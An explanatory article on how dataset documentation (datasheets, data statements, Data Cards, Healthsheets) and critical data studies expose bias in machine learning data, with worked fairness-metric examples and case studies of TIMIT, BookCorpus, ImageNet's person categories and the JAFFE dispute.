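# Dataset documentation and critical data studies as ways to expose bias in machine learning data

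## How bias gets into a dataset

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To predict who will repay a loan, a bank's programmers gather records of past borrowers (the dataset) and run a procedure that adjusts a mathematical formula (the model) until its outputs match what those borrowers did. The model tends to pick up whatever regularities the records contain, and some of these may be unfair to a group of people before any model exists.

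Two bodies of work try to expose such faults. Dataset documentation is any structured account of a dataset's origin, contents, labelling, intended uses and limits. Critical data studies is research that treats data as the product of people, institutions and power, and studies how they were made. Both are motivated by the hope that models become fairer once people can see what is wrong with the data, but whether this happens is an empirical question without an obvious answer.

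### Examples, labels and benchmarks

*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (Ciston, 2025) defines the parts of a dataset. An instance is a single example, often a row in a table. A feature is an attribute of the instance, such as an applicant's income or the brightness of a pixel, and is often a column. Somebody has to choose the features, and that choice limits what the data can represent. The label is the answer attached to the instance, such as "repaid" or "dog", which the model learns to predict.

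Annotators are the people who assign labels, and for large collections they are often online workers paid by the task. About 49,000 annotators in 167 countries labelled the image collection ImageNet, according to the textbook chapter *Datasets* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. Other labels come from existing records, such as arrests or diagnoses, that an institution kept for its own purposes.

Developers train the model on one part of the dataset and hold back another part to test it. Ciston compares the training data to a student's study guide and the testing data to the final exam. A dataset becomes a benchmark when many research teams test their models on it and compare scores. One of the oldest benchmarks is TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech that grew out of a 1986 programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The programme's manager wanted to measure progress because funders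 had grown tired of promises about AI. Benchmarks are now the dominant method for evaluating models, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), and researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best earlier score.

A faulty dataset can therefore teach a model something wrong in training and hide the resulting errors in testing, because test scores don't reflect errors on people missing from the test data. Accuracy figures also carry over poorly to new data. Barocas and colleagues report that when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set by the original procedure, every model's score dropped by about as much as the field had gained in five years. Rankings hold up much better, and *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes them as the main benchmark result that carries over to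 other settings. But a ranking doesn't show people harmed by a model's decision how often it fails for people like them.

### Scarce groups, biased labels and proxies

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) uses an international standard's definition of data bias as a property of the data that, if unaddressed, leads a system to perform better or worse for different groups. The paper singles out three such properties.

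A group may be scarce in a dataset. The speech dataset TIMIT has 630 speakers, most of them employees of the electronics company Texas Instruments. Its documentation lists 578 as White and 26 as Black, and 70% of the speakers are men. If a model already fits these recordings well, learning to understand Black speakers, who make up 4% of the total, would barely improve its overall fit. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) collected similar findings from other fields in *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of research on machine learning datasets. Object recognition datasets drew their images overwhelmingly from Western countries, and a standard English dataset for working out whom a pronoun refers to had few female pronouns. Scarcity gets the most attention and is the easiest of these faults to detect, because it can be found by counting, but Ceccon and colleagues doubt that it does the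 most harm.

Label bias occurs when labels are wrong, or defined differently, in a way that disadvantages one group. Police make more arrests in poorer neighbourhoods partly because they patrol them more, so a dataset that uses arrests to measure crime overstates crime there. People with poor access to doctors have undiagnosed illnesses, so their medical records make them look healthier than they are.

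Ordinary labelling mistakes differ from label bias because they need not affect any particular group, but they can still change which model scores higher. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) covers ten datasets, and on the corrected version of ImageNet a small model overtakes a larger one if the share of originally mislabelled test images rises by just 6%. Biased labels, by contrast, err consistently in one direction, and a model that learns them perfectly reproduces the bias and scores full marks against those labels.

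Much annotation is interpretation, as Paullada and colleagues stress, so even a more careful team would not have found one true set of labels. Their survey found that practitioners widely fail to treat annotation this way. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, much of the difference between the new version and the original came from how many annotators had to agree before an image got its label, and changing that threshold produced very different datasets.

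The third fault is the presence of proxies, features that let a model infer group membership without being told it. Because of proxies, deleting the column that records race or sex, the most obvious remedy, does not work. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, explain that this "fairness through unawareness" fails because other features encode the same information. The first name on a résumé is a proxy. Sometimes a combination of features reveals the group even though no single feature does, as with browsing history. To measure how strong the proxies in a dataset are, Ceccon and colleagues train a second model to predict the group from the remaining features. If it predicts well, deleting the column has hidden very little. Proxies become dangerous together with biased labels, since a model can learn that the records treat one group worse only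 if it can tell who belongs to the group.

### Measuring the fairness gap

A fairness gap is the difference between groups in some stated measure, and the choice of measure matters. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 people, 900 in group A and 100 in group B, and classifies 95% of group A and 75% of group B correctly. It is right for 855 people in group A and 75 in group B, or 930 in all, so its developers can truthfully report an accuracy of 93%. That figure does not show the gap of 20 percentage points between the groups. If accuracy for group B fell to 50%, overall accuracy would still be 90.5%.

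Now suppose the model decides on loans. In group A, 500 people would repay, and the model approves 475 of them, along with 20 who would default. In group B, 40 people would repay, and the model approves 20 of them, along with 5 who would default. The accuracy figures are the same as before, but there are now three gaps to report.

| Measure | Meaning here | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
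| Error rate | Share of people the model gets wrong | 5% | 25% | 20 points |
| Selection rate | Share of people the model approves | 55% | 25% | 30 points |
| True positive rate | Share of those who would repay whom the model approves | 95% | 50% | 45 points |

The last row is the widest because most of the errors in group B are refusals of people who would have repaid the money. Hardt and colleagues proposed equal true positive rates as a test of fairness and named it equal opportunity. They had two objections to the older test, equal selection rates, which is called demographic parity.

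One complaint about requiring equal selection rates is that a lender can pass the test while still treating people badly. If this lender approved 30 more applicants from group B, all of whom would default, both groups would have a selection rate of 55%, but half of group B's good borrowers would still be denied loans. Critics point out that this can happen without malice when the lender has too little data on a group to choose well. The other complaint is that a model that makes no mistakes can fail the test. A perfect model would approve 56% of group A and 40% of group B here, because those are the shares who would repay.

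Equal opportunity also has a weakness, because it assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose the label in the lender's files records an old loan officer's verdict rather than actual repayment, and the officer had judged the same 20 good borrowers in group B whom the model now refuses to be bad risks. Scored against those files, the model is 95% accurate in both groups. The gap in error rate has disappeared and the true positive rate in group B has risen to 100%, but no applicant is better off. Only the selection rate, which ignores the labels, still shows the 30-point gap. This is why Ceccon and colleagues consider the selection rate especially useful where reliable labels are hard to get, as in hiring and criminal justice.

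Fairness measures can also give conflicting results on real data. Fairness researchers often use the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Barocas and colleagues report that a standard model is about 85% accurate overall and nearly 93% accurate for women. Only 11% of the women in the data earn more than $50,000, against 31% of the men, so a model that always predicted "no" would be correct for about 89% of the women. Women fare worse on true positive rate. Ceccon and colleagues trained a model whose true positive rate was 8 points lower for women than for men, meaning it was less likely to recognise a woman with a high income than a man with one.

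A model usually cannot satisfy every reasonable test of fairness at once. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes the best-known result, which has two independent proofs. If repayment rates differ between groups, then outside a few special cases, a model cannot have both equal error rates across groups (for good borrowers refused and for bad ones approved) and predictions that mean the same thing in each group, so that a predicted 70% chance of repayment is a 70% chance in every group. A claim that better data made a model "fairer" is therefore incomplete without the measure of fairness used.

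Ferrara also warns that gaps measured on small groups are noisy. With 100 people in group B, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way. With 20 people, the margin grows to about 19 points, so a gap of 20 points could be little more than chance. Having too few people from a group in the test data therefore makes unfairness hard to establish as well as easy to overlook.

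### Documentation and critique

Datasets with such faults became widely used partly because nobody had to say much about them. Paullada and colleagues borrow the term "laissez-faire" for the field's attitude to collecting data, and they quote one data scientist's summary of it: "if it is available to us, we ingest it". Even a celebrated dataset can have gaps in its history. MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, was built by reshuffling handwritten digits from Census Bureau employees and high school students. The exact procedure was then lost, and two researchers had to work it out two decades later by matching images.

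Losses like that one are a reason to document datasets. The makers of a dataset know things about it that later users cannot easily recover, so they should write them down. They can use a datasheet, which answers a set list of questions, a shorter description on the site that hosts the data, or fields that software can read.

Dataset makers can document only what they have noticed, and some objections to a dataset concern the decision to build it. Paullada and colleagues describe a 2020 competition in which systems had to rank German students by IQ scores and grades, using only short texts the students had written. Even flawless documentation would not have removed the objection that such texts are no basis for judging anyone's intelligence.

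Critical data studies grew out of questions of this second sort. The researchers danah boyd and Kate Crawford raised several of them in a talk at Oxford in September 2011, *Six Provocations for Big Data*, and published a fuller version, *Critical Questions for Big Data*, the next year (boyd and Crawford, 2012). They disputed the popular view that data need no interpretation if there are enough of them. Researchers who "clean" a dataset are judging which attributes count and which to ignore. A very large sample can also still be skewed. News coverage of research on Twitter referred to millions of "people", but Twitter's users were a particular subset of people, some had several accounts, and some accounts were automated. Boyd and Crawford also asked whether researchers may use a post merely because they can access it, and what follows when only the companies that hold the data can check claims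 about them.

The geographers Craig Dalton and Jim Thatcher named the field of critical data studies in a 2014 essay for Society and Space, *What does a critical data studies look like*. Iliadis and Russo's *Critical Data Studies* credits them with the first explicit reference to it. Dalton and Thatcher began by asking, "Whose data? On what terms? To what ends?" They argued that data are never raw, because someone has already decided, with a purpose in mind, what to record and what to throw away. They wanted researchers to keep using large datasets but combine them with interviews and fieldwork, which can help explain why people do what they do.

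For machine learning, this means asking who decided what counts as data and who bears the consequences. Those people may not be in the dataset at all. Ciston separates "data subjects", whose information went into the dataset, from "data subjectees", whom its use affects, such as a traveller who has to pass a face scanner to board a flight. Counting the first group may reveal little about the second. Ciston also argues that a more complete dataset may do more harm in an unjust system, so more representation is not always the solution.

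The two approaches can work together. Neff, Tanweer and colleagues argue in *Critique and Contribute* that data science would improve if its critics took part in it, and that their criticism would improve if they paid attention to data scientists' daily work.

Exposing a bias only helps if the information exists, someone reads it, someone acts on it, and the model becomes fairer as a result. The process can fail at any of these steps. Many datasheets are incomplete, as Ciston notes. A developer may read that a dataset has few examples from a group but have no other data to use, or may collect more and find the model no fairer because the problem was in the labels. TIMIT's makers published the number of Black speakers along with the recordings, but early speech recognition systems still had significant racial biases in how well they worked.

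## Datasheets for Datasets, and the datasheet written for BookCorpus

Every electronic component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every machine learning dataset have one too. They circulated a first draft in March 2018, revised their list of questions over about two years, and published the final version in *Communications of the ACM* in 2021.

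A variation that seems trivial in a single electronic component can have serious consequences once the component is part of a larger system. In a January 2020 draft of "Datasheets for Datasets", Gebru and colleagues compared biases in a dataset to a faulty capacitor, whose effects can spread through a whole circuit. The analogy is imperfect because manufacturers write datasheets to complement international standards for making and testing components, which close to 20,000 experts help set. Datasets had no comparable standards. Gebru and colleagues also cautioned in the draft that a datasheet does not verify what a dataset contains. Its readers have to rely on the honesty and diligence of whoever wrote it.

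Gebru and colleagues wrote the questions for both makers and users of datasets. Makers are supposed to read most of the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans. For the same reason, the proposal rules out automating the answers. Users should learn enough from the answers to pick a suitable dataset and avoid misusing it. Journalists, policy makers and the people whose information is in the data may also find a datasheet useful.

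The questions changed a good deal in testing. Gebru and colleagues first tried them on two well-documented datasets, one of face photographs and one of film reviews, and then gave them to product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid a separate group of questions on law and ethics, so Gebru and colleagues moved these into the other groups, where they got more answers. After hearing from lawyers, they also replaced questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones, so that people filling in a datasheet don't have to make legal judgments.

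### What the questions can reveal

The published list has 50 questions in seven groups, which roughly follow the life of a dataset. Each group also ends with an invitation to add other comments.

| Group | Example of a question, in brief | What an honest answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who paid for the dataset, and for what task? | A funder's interests, or a purpose far from the new use |
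| Composition | Which subpopulations does it identify, and in what shares? | Scarce groups |
| Collection | Did someone observe the information, report it or infer it? | Label bias, such as ages guessed by a model |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What did the makers change or remove, and did they keep the raw data? | Groups or dialects lost in cleaning |
| Uses | For which tasks should nobody use it? | Harm in a setting the data do not suit |
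| Distribution | Which licences and restrictions apply? | Whether outsiders can get the data and check them |
| Maintenance | Is there a list of errors, and who corrects them? | Known faults that live on in old copies |

The datasheet questions are most useful for revealing which groups are scarce in a dataset. The section on composition is the longest, with 15 questions. They cover whether the data are a sample, how well the sample represents the larger set, and what share of the data each subpopulation makes up. The documentation of the speech dataset TIMIT had in effect covered the last of these decades earlier.

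Label bias is harder to catch with a datasheet. Makers describe any labels, how they obtained the data, and who did the work and for what pay. But no question covers the annotators' backgrounds or how often they disagreed. A truthful answer can also leave readers unaware of bias. The maker of a crime dataset could write that the labels are arrests, but only readers who know about uneven policing would see the problem.

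Datasheets for Datasets covers proxies least. Makers say whether the data reveal sensitive facts such as race or religion, and whether someone could identify individuals by combining the data with other sources. No question covers how well the remaining features predict group membership. Makers couldn't answer that from memory and would need a calculation, like the second model that Ceccon and colleagues train. The only question that explicitly mentions unfair treatment is in the section on uses, where makers should report anything about the data that might lead to stereotyping or worse service for some groups.

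### BookCorpus

Many influential datasets were already in use when the proposal appeared, so people other than their makers may have to write the datasheets. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) provides such a datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of free e-books. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had gathered the books from the self-publishing site Smashwords to train a system that matched film dialogue to passages in novels.

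Developers then used the collection much more widely to train language models, which are programs that learn to predict and produce text. Google used it for BERT, which later helped process almost every English search query, and OpenAI used it for its early GPT models. By April 2021 developers had trained more than thirty influential language models partly on BookCorpus. The only documentation they had was a short description and six statistics from the original paper, including counts of 11,038 books and about 985 million words.

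By then the makers no longer offered the dataset and told visitors to their website to collect their own version. Bandy and Vincent got the original files from the site through a security hole, which they reported to the makers. For comparison they used BookCorpusOpen, a 2020 replica by Shawn Presser, and Smashwords21, a larger dataset they built to cover every book listed on Smashwords. They went through all the datasheet questions and added some of their own, such as who wrote the books and why. The files exactly matched many of the statistics in the original paper, but Bandy and Vincent could not confirm that Google or anyone else had trained models on this exact version.

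Counting the books for the datasheet showed that only 7,185 of the 11,038 in BookCorpus are distinct, so 35% of the collection consists of repeats. Of the distinct books, 4,255 appear once, 2,101 appear twice, 823 appear three or four times, and six appear five times. Training a model on all the files gives each of those six books five times its proper weight. The collection also has 98 empty files, and 655 files fall short of the makers' minimum of 20,000 words, which suggests that many books lost part of their text.

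The makers of BookCorpus counted 2,865 romances, which is 26% of the books and nearly twice the number of fantasy novels. That is a significantly larger share than in BookCorpusOpen. Bandy and Vincent point out that no correct mix of genres exists, and that what counts as a skew depends on how people use the data. They worry that many of the romances contain explicit scenes and gender stereotypes. One book in the collection has a warning for adult readers, and its tags on Smashwords include "alpha male" and "submissive female". Unlike people who choose such a book, people who use a language model trained on it do not know what they are getting.

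BookCorpus doesn't list its authors, so Bandy and Vincent estimated their number from Smashwords21, where 29,272 authors had contributed 65,556 free books. They arrived at about 3,490 authors, but their calculation swaps two digits, using 7,815 books instead of 7,185, and the corrected figure is about 3,200. Both figures assume that the two collections had the same ratio of authors to books. In Smashwords21, the top 10% of authors by word count wrote 59% of the words in the free books, so contributions to BookCorpus are probably very uneven too.

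Bandy and Vincent could not determine which religious viewpoints BookCorpus represents, because its files carry no subject information. The two comparison datasets do carry it, and they show that Smashwords as a whole has too many books about Christianity and BookCorpusOpen has too many about Islam. Their records give a book's subject but not its viewpoint, so an atheist may have written a book listed under Islam. Other researchers' tests suggest that some language models trained on BookCorpus favour Christianity, which fits the pattern on Smashwords but can't establish where the preference came from.

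Nobody told the books' authors about BookCorpus or asked for their consent. One of them later told The Guardian that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book". Many of the books forbid copying. A sentence prohibiting redistribution "for commercial or non-commercial purposes" appears 111 times in the files, and a very similar one appears 109 times. The writers also had no way to withdraw their books. Bandy and Vincent matched 2,680 of the books to current listings on Smashwords and found that 323 of them now cost money, for a total of $930.18. They left the question of whether distributing the collection was illegal to lawyers, and acknowledged that their own analysis also went against the copyright notices.

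Bandy and Vincent could not answer several of the datasheet's questions. They wrote "Unknown" for who collected the books and how those people were paid, when the books were collected, and whether anyone had kept the raw data. On ethical review they could only write "Likely no", because the original paper does not mention one. The dataset's makers could have answered all of these questions in a few minutes at the time.

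For scarce groups, the most important question is whether a dataset identifies subpopulations. BookCorpus does not, so nobody can tell from the files how many of its authors are women or how many come from outside the United States. Bandy and Vincent found most of the faults by counting, matching and searching the files, which makes their datasheet as much a dataset audit as documentation. They did not train a model on a corrected BookCorpus, so their work does not show how much the duplicates and the romances affected models built on the original.

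### What related schemes add

Several teams proposed other formats around the same time or adapted the datasheet to their own field. Each of these formats covers something that the datasheet's general questions leave out.

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed that dataset makers describe who produced the language in a dataset and who labelled it. In a data statement, makers give the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class of the speakers (a term that includes writers) and of the annotators, along with any relevant training the annotators have had. They also explain how they chose the texts. The statement covers annotators because their backgrounds influence how they perceive the language they label. The full statement goes with the dataset, and every paper that uses the dataset includes a summary of 60 to 100 words.

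Their worked example covers about 19,000 tweets labelled for hate speech. It describes the 16 expert annotators in detail: 13 women and three men, 11 of them white Europeans, most with Danish as their native language. For the 1,065 crowdworkers who also labelled tweets, it gives only countries of residence. The statement also shows how the search terms shaped the data. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to an Australian television show, My Kitchen Rules, so a hate speech detector trained on them would learn from a narrow range of abuse.

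Bender and Friedman were especially concerned with what they call emergent bias, which arises when people use a system on a population it wasn't built for. In their plausible but invented example, a US hospital shares its software for spotting outbreaks from tweets with a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria. One component filters out tweets that aren't in English, but its developers trained it on edited American and British text, so it discards most of the tweets from Abuja. If the component had come with a data statement, the Nigerian hospital's staff could have noticed the mismatch before relying on the system. Bender and Friedman accept that the benefits of data statements can't be demonstrated in advance.

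Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major revised the data statement format in *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2021). Their version has fifteen elements, and they tell writers to state what they do not know. The data statement in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) follows this practice by listing the age and gender of the original speakers as unknown. It also reports that the four annotators were African American students aged 20 to 28 who spoke African American Language and earned $18 to $27 an hour. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) brings similar concerns into the datasheet format. Makers of speech datasets report how they defined each linguistic group, what share of the dataset each group makes up, and whether speakers switch between languages.

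*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018) proposes a standard display of a dataset's "ingredients", modeled on food packaging. People write some parts of the label and statistical software computes others, which makes it better suited than a datasheet to finding faults that the dataset's makers have not noticed, including proxies. Some of the calculations compare the dataset with another that developers treat as the truth. If that second dataset is biased, the label could make a skewed dataset look normal, a risk noted in the paper. A later release of the label adopted some of the datasheet questions.

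Google's Data Cards are meant for large companies, where many people who approve or use a dataset are not specialists. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson developed the format over two years by writing 22 cards with 12 teams (*Data Cards*, 2022). The template covers 31 themes and splits each into questions of increasing depth. A card might first state whether a dataset contains sensitive attributes such as race, then whether the makers collected them on purpose, and finally why they did so and how this could affect the dataset's use. Makers found the last kind of question hardest to answer, but it was also the most useful for judging risk.

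Two of the cards show how documentation can be useful inside a company. One described a set of 30,000 images in which annotators had marked people's apparent gender and age. Nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown", and reviewers could not tell whether that was acceptable. The team traced the unknown labels to the small size of many figures, since 30% of the marked boxes took up less than 1% of the image, and added this to the card. The other card described a set of Wikipedia biographies, made because translation models were guessing people's gender from their names. Writing it took about 20 hours and led the team to rethink how it had selected the data and defined gender. Pushkarna and colleagues judged that the dataset was better as a result, but they had helped to write the card, and they did not measure whether any model became fairer.

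Medical data raise problems that the datasheet's general questions don't cover. Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 experts for *Healthsheet*, a medical version of the datasheet, and tested it on three public datasets. They added questions about dataset versions, because hospitals and health apps keep adding records, and about who was able to take part. Two of their datasets concern multiple sclerosis, which can cause tremors and poor eyesight, so a study that collects its data through a phone app may lose some of the sickest patients.

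Labels were among the interviewees' greatest concerns. One pointed out that the definition of a heart attack can depend on a blood test or on symptoms, and that the choice can exclude women and ethnic minorities. Similarly, the makers of the standard disability scale for multiple sclerosis defined it on men in US Army hospitals during the Second World War. The interviewees disagreed about whether a Healthsheet should record the research team's demographics. Supporters connected the make-up of research teams to what gets funded. For example, sickle cell disease, which mainly affects Black people, receives far less research money than cystic fibrosis, which is about as severe but mainly affects white people. One sceptic replied that a cystic fibrosis dataset would still be a cystic fibrosis dataset if every researcher were Black. Rostamzadeh and colleagues kept the question and added another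 about the team's expertise.

The STANDING Together recommendations, which Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) published in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, have broader backing than any of these formats. According to *Data Fit for Health Equity*, over 350 people from 58 countries took part in four rounds of voting on them, and a committee of patients and members of the public helped set the scope. The recommendations call for open reporting of a dataset's limits and biases. Beyond documentation, they call on developers to look actively for ways bias could enter while they build a system, so developers share responsibility with the people who made the data.

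### Time, foresight and incentives

Gebru and colleagues did not intend their datasheet questions to be prescriptive, and expected companies and research fields to change them, as happened in the medical and speech versions. They also acknowledged that makers cannot anticipate every use of a dataset. The makers of BookCorpus, for example, wanted to match novels to films. Duplicates did little harm to that project, and the makers could hardly have known to warn the developers of BERT about them.

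Another limit is that dataset makers often lack the demographic information needed to find bias. Sometimes collecting it would intrude on people's privacy, and those who scrape data from the web usually can't ask for it. The 2020 draft suggests using aggregate figures where they exist. The Enron email dataset, for example, doesn't give individual employees' demographics, but figures for the whole workforce are available. A datasheet also goes out of date quickly if the data change constantly, and the draft warns that a datasheet's contents may expose the organisation behind the dataset to legal risk.

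Gebru and colleagues concede that writing a datasheet will always take time, although it may save dataset makers from answering the same questions repeatedly. Pushkarna and colleagues saw teams try to save effort by copying finished cards from similar datasets instead of starting from the template, which passed on answers that were wrong for their own data. Teams also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer, so readers couldn't tell whether a question didn't apply or nobody knew the answer. Bender and colleagues wanted to prevent this confusion by having writers state explicitly what is missing.

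It would take an experiment to show whether engineers act differently after reading a good datasheet, but most engineers never get to read one. When Rostamzadeh and colleagues checked, the datasheet proposal had 574 citations, and all but a few of the citing papers praised the idea without including a datasheet. Their interviewees blamed a lack of credit for the work, and one suggested that universities count shared datasets when deciding on promotions. Another admitted that the maker of a peculiar dataset might prefer to hide its peculiarities, and imagined that regulation would one day make such reports compulsory.

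## ImageNet's categories of people

Publishing information about a dataset does not guarantee that anyone will examine it. ImageNet's creators described their method in 2009 and put the collection, which did most to launch modern computer vision, online. Its 21,841 categories included 2,832 for people, among them "loser", "kleptomaniac" and several racial slurs. Researchers rarely discussed these categories for about ten years.

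### From a dictionary to a dataset

ImageNet's co-creator Fei-Fei Li wanted to "map out the entire world of objects", so the team needed a list of things to find pictures of. They took it from WordNet, a database built at Princeton in the 1980s that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges them in a hierarchy, so that a coffee table is a kind of table. Because WordNet is meant to cover the language, it contains insults and many words for things that can't be photographed. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, report that the team dropped every entry whose definition included a warning such as "offensive" or "slur". Many offensive entries had no warning and stayed in. The hierarchy also reflected judgements about people, placing a category for intersex people under "bisexual", which was itself under "sensualist".

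The team then ran each term through several search engines, adding related words and translations. Search engines favour the most distinctive pictures for a term, even when the term describes nothing visible. Nobody can reliably tell from a photograph that someone is Bahamian, but a search will return people in traditional Bahamian costume. Similarly, ImageNet's pictures of mothers mostly show women holding children. Many of the photographs were selfies and holiday snaps, and the people in them did not know that researchers were using their pictures.

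Only about 10% of the search results matched the term, so the team paid online workers to check them. Each worker saw one term, its definition and a set of candidate images, and clicked on every image that fitted. People tend to answer yes when asked whether a picture shows something. The team required more agreement among workers for difficult terms, but kept any category for which some images passed. A child in sunglasses was labelled a "failure, loser", and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane was labelled a "snob".

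Most researchers used only the 1,000 categories chosen for an annual contest. Just three of these are categories of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The other categories of people mattered mainly to researchers who trained models on the full collection, where those categories contained about 8% of the images.

### Genealogy as a method

A count of the images could show that few of the people in ImageNet have dark skin, but explaining why the dataset has a category for kleptomaniacs takes a history of the dataset. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) call this kind of history a genealogy, borrowing the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for tracing how practices that now seem natural came about. Datasets suit this approach because they work like infrastructure. Once a dataset is popular, people build on it without thinking about it and forget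 the many choices that went into it.

Denton and colleagues ask four questions, with different sources for each. They read a dataset's accompanying papers and documentation to learn how its makers justify their decisions. They want to interview a benchmark's creators and others who worked on it to learn how it came to exist. They use citations and links between institutions to study how a dataset becomes authoritative in its field. Finally, they propose spending time in computer science laboratories, because the small negotiations behind a dataset seldom leave a written record.

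A genealogy examines the people who designed a dataset rather than the groups missing from it. Counting missing groups can prompt researchers to collect more data about them, and Denton and colleagues worry that this means gathering still more from people who are already heavily watched. They also argue that showing how a dataset works achieves little unless outsiders can contest and change it. Their paper is a plan for research, however, so it cannot show whether genealogies lead to better datasets.

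### "Excavating AI"

The main inspiration for this plan was *Excavating AI*, a September 2019 essay by the artist Trevor Paglen and Kate Crawford, who had earlier questioned big data with danah boyd. Crawford and Paglen argue that ImageNet's problems go deeper than offensive labels. Training a model to recognise a category from pictures makes sense only if the category is stable and its members have something visible in common. These assumptions mostly hold for apples but fail for debtors, because a face doesn't show whether someone owes money. ImageNet even had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, although a promotion doesn't change a person's appearance.

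If that is right, "kleptomaniac" is a different kind of fault from the label errors and label bias described earlier. A more careful annotator could have labelled a mislabelled dog correctly, but no annotator could tell from a photograph that someone is a kleptomaniac. Crawford and Paglen compare the practice to physiognomy, the discredited belief that faces reveal character. They extend the argument to race and gender, citing UTKFace, a set of over 20,000 faces sorted into two genders and five races. Officials in apartheid South Africa also classified people partly by appearance, and reclassified many of them, some more than once. Crawford and Paglen conclude that deleting offensive terms or balancing skin tones does not easily solve the problem, because classifying people is itself political.

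*ImageNet Roulette*, a public project, let people upload photographs of themselves to see how a model trained only on the person categories would label them. Paglen describes it as a provocation, meant to show that classifying people this way is "unscientific at best, and deeply harmful at worst". The project vividly showed what the labels mean when applied to a real face. It is weaker evidence about products in use, because its model could choose only from those labels and, as the essay acknowledges, developers typically used ImageNet to recognise objects.

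### Michael Lyons's objection

The essay's first worked example was JAFFE, a set of 213 photographs of Japanese women making facial expressions. Crawford and Paglen wrote that it was meant to help software recognise emotions, and that it assumed a fixed link between a woman's face and her feelings. Michael Lyons, who created JAFFE in 1996 with Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba, rejected both claims.

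Lyons (2021), in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, explains that the JAFFE images began with ten women volunteers, who photographed themselves posing six expressions and a blank face. Sixty other women then rated how strongly each picture showed each expression. The researchers compared these ratings with a mathematical model of human vision and did not train any software. A file supplied with the images includes a warning that the expressions are always mixtures and that the labels record only what the volunteers were trying to pose. JAFFE became a training set only after Lyons began sharing it and a visiting computer scientist proposed a joint project.

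Lyons is right about the purpose, and the journal that reprinted the essay eventually cut the sentence about it. But his figures also partly support the essay's broader concern. Viewers rated fear highest in only 25% of the fear pictures. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants but only 34% of Americans recognised anger in one of the angry poses. Many computer scientists later used JAFFE as a benchmark for classifying expressions, and a model scored against the posed labels would have to call a face fearful to be marked correct, even where most viewers saw something else. Lyons had documented the problem from the start, but many of the people who needed the warning apparently never read it.

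Lyons's other objection, in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020), is that Crawford and Paglen showed JAFFE's faces without the volunteers' consent at exhibitions in Milan and Paris linked to the fashion house Prada. The volunteers had agreed only to non-commercial scientific use. Visitors and press photographers spread the pictures online, and Getty Images offered for sale a photograph in which one of the women was clearly recognisable. She was shocked when Lyons told her, and he spent several days getting it taken down. Prada's foundation maintained that the exhibitions were non-commercial research, but Lyons points out that visitors to the Milan show had to buy tickets and that the museum shop sold a catalogue containing the images.

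Crawford had said that people who recognised themselves in the exhibition could ask to be removed. Lyons answers that consent means nothing unless it is given beforehand. The criticism is serious because the essay itself condemns ImageNet's makers for using photographs without people's knowledge. *Correction to: Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2021) reports that the journal's editor removed a figure over copyright and consent concerns. This does not refute the argument about classification, but it shows that critics who exhibit a dataset can repeat one of the harms they describe.

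### Repairing the categories

Yang and colleagues, including Li, began work on ImageNet's person categories in autumn 2018, about a year before the essay appeared. They sorted the categories in two steps.

| Group of person categories | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Acceptable, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
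| Acceptable and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

Twelve graduate students first flagged slurs and insults as offensive, and flagged as sensitive any label that could hurt if misapplied, such as "orphan" or "Zen Buddhist". Online workers then rated how easily each remaining term brought a picture to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Yang and colleagues set the cutoff at an average of 4, which included "rock star" (4.86) and excluded "bookworm" (3.77). Only about one in eight of the unflagged categories passed.

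Yang and colleagues themselves point out a flaw in the rating. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, probably because people with a daughter can easily imagine her, although a stranger couldn't pick out a daughter in a photograph. The workers rated how easily a word brings an image to mind, but a vision model needs images that show the word applies.

High accuracy does not show that a category is sound either, because a classifier can score well on a category whose pictures do not show what its name claims. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the acceptable categories, and it was 64% accurate on those that were easy to picture and 53% accurate on the others. Yet it scored 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. Many of those pictures showed old artefacts, some with no people in them, so the classifier could succeed by recognising unusual objects.

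Next they took 100 images from each of the 139 remaining categories with enough material, and had online workers record the apparent gender, skin colour and age group of the people in them. At least two workers, and at least half of those who saw an image, had to agree on an answer. Women were underrepresented overall. On average, only 6.2% of a category's images were labelled "dark" for skin colour. The exceptions mostly followed stereotypes, such as rappers (66%) and basketball players (35%). The figure for first ladies was 52% because most of the pictures were of Michelle Obama.

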